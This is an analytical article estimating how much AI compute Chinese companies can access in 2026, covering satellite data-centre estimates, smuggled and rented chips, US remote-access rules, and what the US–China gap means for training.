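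However, the chips at Zhangbei may not be H20s. Half of the site opened around the start of 2026, when Alibaba had been unable to order H20s freely for months but was shipping its own Zhenwu chips in large numbers. The Zhenwu 810E reportedly performs about as well as the H20, so assuming Zhenwu chips instead might leave the estimate of 32,000 H100e almost unchanged, but the site would then count as a domestic-chip data centre rather than a foreign-chip one.

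Epoch AI also did not see the second half of the site in full operation. In an image from December 2025, some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings. Warm air would have melted it, so those chillers were idle. Epoch AI nonetheless counts Buildings 4 to 6 as running from 3 January 2026, because it expected the remaining work to be finished by then. It may well be right, since a data centre in northern Hebei needs little mechanical cooling in midwinter and could run all its servers with some chillers off. But without a later image, there is direct evidence for only 16,000 of the 32,000 H100e.

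### What the images leave out

Huawei owns the chips at Horinger but rents computing power to customers whom outsiders cannot identify. A leading lab could have a whole building to itself, or thousands of companies could each be using a few chips. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a mix of users. They infer that much of the campus is for AI because Huawei's documents describe "hypernode" servers there, which are designed mainly for training and running large models.

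Satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training models or running them for users, because the fans turn the same way for both. If Huawei could join all the chips at Horinger into one cluster and run them as efficiently as Meituan ran its own, it could repeat the pre-training of LongCat-2.0 in about eight days. It could also use them all year to answer chatbot users' questions.

It is also unclear whether all the chips could be used to train a single model. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. At Horinger, the South zone has about 62,000 H100e and the West zone 19,000. If Huawei has not linked the zones with a fast network, the largest training run would have to fit in the South zone.

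Capacity also doesn't show how heavily the machines are used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that its figures describe the power a site can draw, not what it draws on a given day. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For Horinger's 170 MW, that would be 102 to 136 MW.

Small sites are the largest gap in outside estimates. Epoch AI finds data centres below 100 MW much harder to discover, and many important Chinese installations are smaller than that. Alibaba's first 10,000 Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan would need only about 8 MW if each used as much power as an H20 at Zhangbei. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends would need about 24 MW and could fit into part of one building on someone else's campus. Some larger sites may also lack obvious outdoor cooling equipment, as Amazon's standard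 data centres do, even though one of those can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits that help confirm what the images show. Adding up the Chinese entries would therefore miss much of the country's computing power, and could list some sites with the wrong chip or owner.

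## How much compute Chinese labs can use in total

Satellite images miss too many sites to give a national total, so analysts count chips instead. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e. Domestic chips made up about a third of that, and foreign chips rented abroad slightly more. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post.

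### The four parts of the total

ChinaTalk added up four kinds of supply:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Foreign chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

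Huawei's 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 H100 equivalents of the compute from domestic chips. Alibaba's 470,000 T-Head chips add only 70,500, because ChinaTalk rates each one no faster than an Nvidia H20.

ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports, since the sellers are public companies that report their revenue, but estimates of these imports still differ widely. ChinaTalk counts about 237,500 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, while CSIS counts 790,000. If CSIS is right and half of them were H800s, China has about 365,000 H100e more than ChinaTalk estimates.

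The largest group of legal imports is 1.5 million H20s. They add only 224,000 H100e to the total, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 1.8 million H100s. China is therefore much better equipped for inference than the table implies.

The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's range for the total. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are unrelated, the 90% range should be narrower. But ChinaTalk also says it trusts the total only to within an order of magnitude. Another ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, separately estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. This makes the estimate more credible, though with errors this large the close match is partly luck.

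### Counting each chip once

Rented chips are easy to count twice. A chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia is both American-owned and accessible to a Chinese company, so adding American-owned compute to Chinese-accessible compute includes it in both totals. ChinaTalk compares its figure of 2.8 million H100e for China with the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide, which gives China about 14%. American companies are not limited to the other 86%, because they can also rent some of the overseas chips counted in China's share.

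Smuggled chips can also be counted twice. If a Malaysian firm imports a server and secretly sends it on to China, the server may still appear in estimates of Malaysia's capacity. If analysts assume that Chinese companies rent part of that capacity, they count the server once as smuggled and again as rented.

A stock is what companies can use on a given date, and an addition is what they gain over a period:

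stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + additions − chips retired or no longer rented

ChinaTalk's total is the stock of compute at a point in time, without deducting worn-out chips. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e for Huawei is the amount added during 2026. Adding the two would double-count some Huawei chips from the first months of 2026, which ChinaTalk's total already includes. Rented compute can also drop out of the total much faster than owned compute, because leases end.

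### Comparing the estimates

The Substrate, an online publication, estimated how many chips China would acquire in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. One B300 equals about 2.3 H100e at 8-bit precision.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Stock, including rented chips | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |
| The Substrate, for 2026 | One year's additions, without rented chips | 320,000 B300-equivalents for training (about 730,000 H100e) | 150,000–600,000 B300-equivalents |
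| Epoch AI, for 2026 | Huawei's production in one year | 880,000 H100e | 720,000 without smuggled memory |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Stock, including rented chips | 4.6 million H100e | Not reported |

For inference, The Substrate's figure for 2026 is about 670,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice its figure for training. The chips are the same, but training depends mainly on arithmetic and inference more on memory. The chips available in China are much closer to the B300 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic:

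| Chip | Share of a B300's 8-bit speed | Share of a B300's memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 7% | 50% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 22% | 50% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 33% | 40% |
| Nvidia H200 | 44% | 60% |

A company with 100,000 Ascend 950DTs would have the equivalent of 22,000 B300s measured by arithmetic throughput, or 50,000 measured by memory bandwidth. Comparisons between China and the United States have to use the same measure for both countries.

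The Substrate's training figure for all Chinese acquisitions is lower than Epoch AI's for Huawei alone. The Substrate expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit domestic production, and Huawei has partly avoided that shortage with the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Epoch AI's figure is still well within The Substrate's range, which goes up to almost 1.4 million H100e.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), an article for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. Of the 20 million H100e above, 15% would be 3 million. If the share counts only chips located in China, the comparable ChinaTalk figure is its total without rentals, 1.8 million. The 15% may date from a time when American companies had installed fewer of Nvidia's newest chips.

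The difference between 2.8 and 4.6 million is harder to explain. Both estimates include about 1 million H100e of rented compute, so compute inside China would have to double in about six months, from 1.8 to 3.6 million. Huawei's entire 2026 production could cover only half of that increase. The Institute for Progress probably assumes much more smuggling than ChinaTalk does.

### Smuggled chips

For 2024, ChinaTalk used the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the total 200,000 times, each time picking a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. The median result was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case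 raised the result by 30%, so the simulation depends heavily on what investigators happen to have found.

SemiAnalysis thinks smuggling is much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, each using about 1.25 kilowatts including supporting equipment, they would come to 1.2 million H100e. A mix of newer chips like the one at Colossus 2 would provide about 1.8 million. Using these figures instead of ChinaTalk's central estimate would explain roughly 40% to 75% of the difference between ChinaTalk's and the Institute for Progress's estimates.

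The public evidence on smuggling comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. That ratio alone does not show smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a server that travelled legally through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch.

The prices are stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, or roughly 500,000 H100e if all were Blackwells. They would need less than 0.5 GW, so the public figures support only about a third of the 1.5 GW. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's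 private data and its belief that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traces individual smuggling routes instead of estimating a total. It uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the owners behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. This evidence does not depend on average prices, and it confirms that smuggling is a large business.

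Smuggled chips are harder to use than legal ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia will not service them, and a buyer who gets a few hundred at a time cannot easily build one large cluster. Smuggled chips may suit inference and small experiments better than training a leading model.

### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials publish a total in exaflops (EFLOPS). At a conference in 2025 they announced 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision for June of that year, according to Tao. H100e counts normally use 8-bit speeds, so the total has to be divided by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second:

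788 EFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 797,000 H100s

Dividing by the 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second would wrongly halve the result. The correct conversion is still approximate, because some older chips gain less than others from 8-bit arithmetic.

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is twice the June figure and far above the 1,037 EFLOPS that IDC had forecast. If officials used speeds at 16-bit precision both times, capacity doubled in six months and reached the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s. If they used 8-bit speeds for the later figure, it is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s and capacity hardly grew.

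The official total also covers only facilities in China, so it leaves out the million or so H100e rented abroad. Data centres are unlikely to declare smuggled chips. But a declared chip counts in full even if it is waiting for a customer. The official total of 797,000 for June 2025 and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China in spring 2026 could therefore both be roughly right.

### Chips rented abroad

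American law did not treat renting out chips as an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

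Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimates a floor and a ceiling. The floor of 670,000 H100e comes from press reports of particular deals. The ceiling starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American labs use leaves 11 million. Further deductions bring the ceiling to about 9 million, the amount available for anyone to rent.

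King considers the floor the more likely figure if the reports are accurate. The total could still be below the floor, since a reported deal may fall through, but journalists have probably missed other deals. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million is not fully independent, because it starts from many of the same reported clusters and applies a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

The Institute for Progress also estimates rented compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026, and in October it forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It expected China's total to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period, so rentals would provide more than 40% of the growth. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. Subtracting the 2.8 million abroad leaves 2.9 million in China, which would require large H200 imports, extensive smuggling or both.

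ByteDance has the best-documented rentals. It is the main tenant of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, whose first phase opened in October 2022, according to AI钦天监. If ByteDance filled all 110 megawatts with chips like those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 130,000 H100e, but a building that opened in 2022 probably has many older chips. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use through Aolani Cloud would provide about 82,000 H100e, as much as Huawei's three running buildings at Horinger.

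ByteDance also rents from Oracle. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. The Substrate expected the companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents, or 570,000 H100e. That would be more than half of the rented total for 2026. ChinaTalk calls the cluster the biggest variable in its own estimate.

Alibaba opened two more data centres in Johor in June 2026, bringing its total in Malaysia to five. It also plans sites in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands. These data centres serve ordinary cloud customers as well as AI, so the number of buildings is a poor guide to how many accelerators they hold. Everlyn and colleagues expected the data-centre capacity that large Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That excludes hundreds of thousands of chips these companies rent from Western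 clouds.

### Tencent's lease from Oracle

According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the Financial Times reported on 1 October 2026, citing two people, that Tencent would lease about 100,000 chips from Oracle for $7 billion. Tencent would have the chips for five years and pay about 30% in advance. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) adds that Tencent wanted them to train its next models and agents.

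Neither company said which chips they were. The price gives a clue:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip per hour

Tencent would pay Oracle $70,000 per chip over five years. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, puts this price 43% below the usual rental price of an H100. The hardware for ByteDance's 36,000 B200s was worth more than $2.5 billion, or at least $69,000 per chip. If Tencent's chips cost Oracle that much, it would have almost nothing left for electricity, the building and profit. The chips were therefore probably older and cheaper than B200s, so the deal would provide about 100,000 H100e instead of the more than 200,000 that B200s would provide.

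Tencent did not get the chips. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) reported on 5 November, citing two people familiar with the plan, that Oracle dropped it after American officials raised concerns. EconoTimes calls the deal a proposal, whereas the October reports described a signed agreement.

Tencent's advance payments for computing power in the third quarter came to nearly $13 billion, while 30% of $7 billion is only $2.1 billion, so it seems to have other large contracts.

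### American limits on renting

In August, before the Oracle deal, a US agency was already mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for significant rentals but does not ban them. Under the rule's text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. This exemption matters most to ByteDance, which can keep large clusters abroad to choose videos for TikTok users. The same chips can also train language models, so the US government will need to know what ByteDance runs on them.

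Nanos and colleagues note that the rule also does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would go further by counting remote access as an export. If the bureau issued rules under the new power, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The analysis also gives the case against a ban, which is that rentals let the American government see what Chinese companies are doing, earn money for American cloud companies and give Washington something to withhold later. In practice, rentals gave the government little of this visibility, because cloud companies did not have to report their Chinese customers.

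The November rule affected the market quickly. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its trade blacklist (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026).

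Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its limits on rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. This implies that rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s would otherwise provide about half of China's compute. The Institute for Progress's forecast of 2.8 million rented H100e predates the new rule and now looks too high, unless Washington grants many licences.

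### What one lab can use for one training run

No lab can use the whole national total, because it is split among dozens of companies, many separate sites and several makes of chip. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips is equivalent to about 8,000 H100e, or 0.3% of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, although DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

Distance from China does not stop a lab from training on chips rented abroad, because little of the data traffic in training leaves the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use these chips for large training runs because of delays on the connection to China. A reader objected that the delay should not matter and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

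A foreign cluster can therefore train a model much faster than the same number of domestic chips. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s could do the estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations needed to train a model like Kimi K3 in about nine days, assuming an MFU of 40% and no interruptions. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days.

Companies with their own clouds can decide which users go without chips. Tencent has held chips back from cloud customers for its own work, and Alibaba plans to give its best new chips to the Qwen team first. Moonshot and Zhipu have to rent from a cloud provider with a large enough cluster to spare, and that provider may be a competitor. Moonshot reportedly gained access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but the November rule puts that access at risk.

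Serving users and training models require the same chips. A company that has 300,000 H100e and needs 60% of them to serve its users has 120,000 left for research. If the final pre-training run takes a fifth of the research computation, as Cunningham assumes, the company can give all 120,000 to that run for about ten weeks of the year, provided they are on one campus with a fast network. If a popular new product then needs another 60,000, the research group loses half its chips.

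A successful model can delay a smaller lab's next one by taking up the compute needed to develop it. When Zhipu released GLM-5, demand used up nearly all the company's spare compute within a week, and it temporarily stopped selling its coding subscription. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after Kimi K3 came close to its server limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

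Labs can avoid some of this by letting others serve their models. Moonshot offers Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud for a share of the revenue, and Zhipu has similar agreements with several foreign cloud companies. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. The chips these companies use do not belong in China's total, because DeepSeek cannot train on them, but they free some of DeepSeek's own chips. The November rule covers compute supplied "to or for" Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster, so lawyers may disagree about whether it covers revenue-sharing agreements.

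### How much the gap matters

Some analysts see the shortage of domestic chips as a large and lasting disadvantage. In an article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, or 1% to 2% as many. The Huawei figure is probably too low. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e is about 390,000 B300-equivalents, or nearly 6% of the US figure. Even then, rentals and smuggling can only partly fill the gap.

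The gap could also last. With strict American controls, Rhodium Group expects it to be 17-fold by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly. By then, Chinese production would affect the gap more than American controls would. With looser controls that let Chinese companies rent from large American clouds, the gap would shrink to between threefold and fivefold.

Others argue that Chinese labs need less compute than these ratios imply. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, reduce the arithmetic needed for each token. In written testimony to a House committee in 2026, Chan argued that Chinese policymakers and companies care more than American ones about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in machines. A country with those aims can succeed without the largest training runs.

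The Institute for Progress's own figures give this view some support. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. If progress depended only on the computation in leading training runs, which grows about 4.2-fold a year, a 16-fold gap would put Chinese labs almost two years behind:

log(16) ÷ log(4.2) ≈ 1.9 years

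The comparison is rough, because national totals do not show the size of each lab's largest training run. Still, Chinese labs must be making up much of the difference with something besides compute. The Institute for Progress attributes much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation helps a lab catch up with less compute, but it works only while someone else builds the stronger model. More efficient designs do not give Chinese labs a lasting advantage over American labs either, because Chinese companies publish many of them and American labs can use them on more chips.

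How much the gap matters therefore depends on the goal. A company running a good chatbot or coding assistant needs enough compute for its users, and China's large stock of chips with fast memory helps with that. But to build the world's best model, a lab needs to match its competitors' training runs. Rhodium Group adds that the gap would matter most if AI systems began to build their own successors, because the country with more compute might then pull steadily further ahead.
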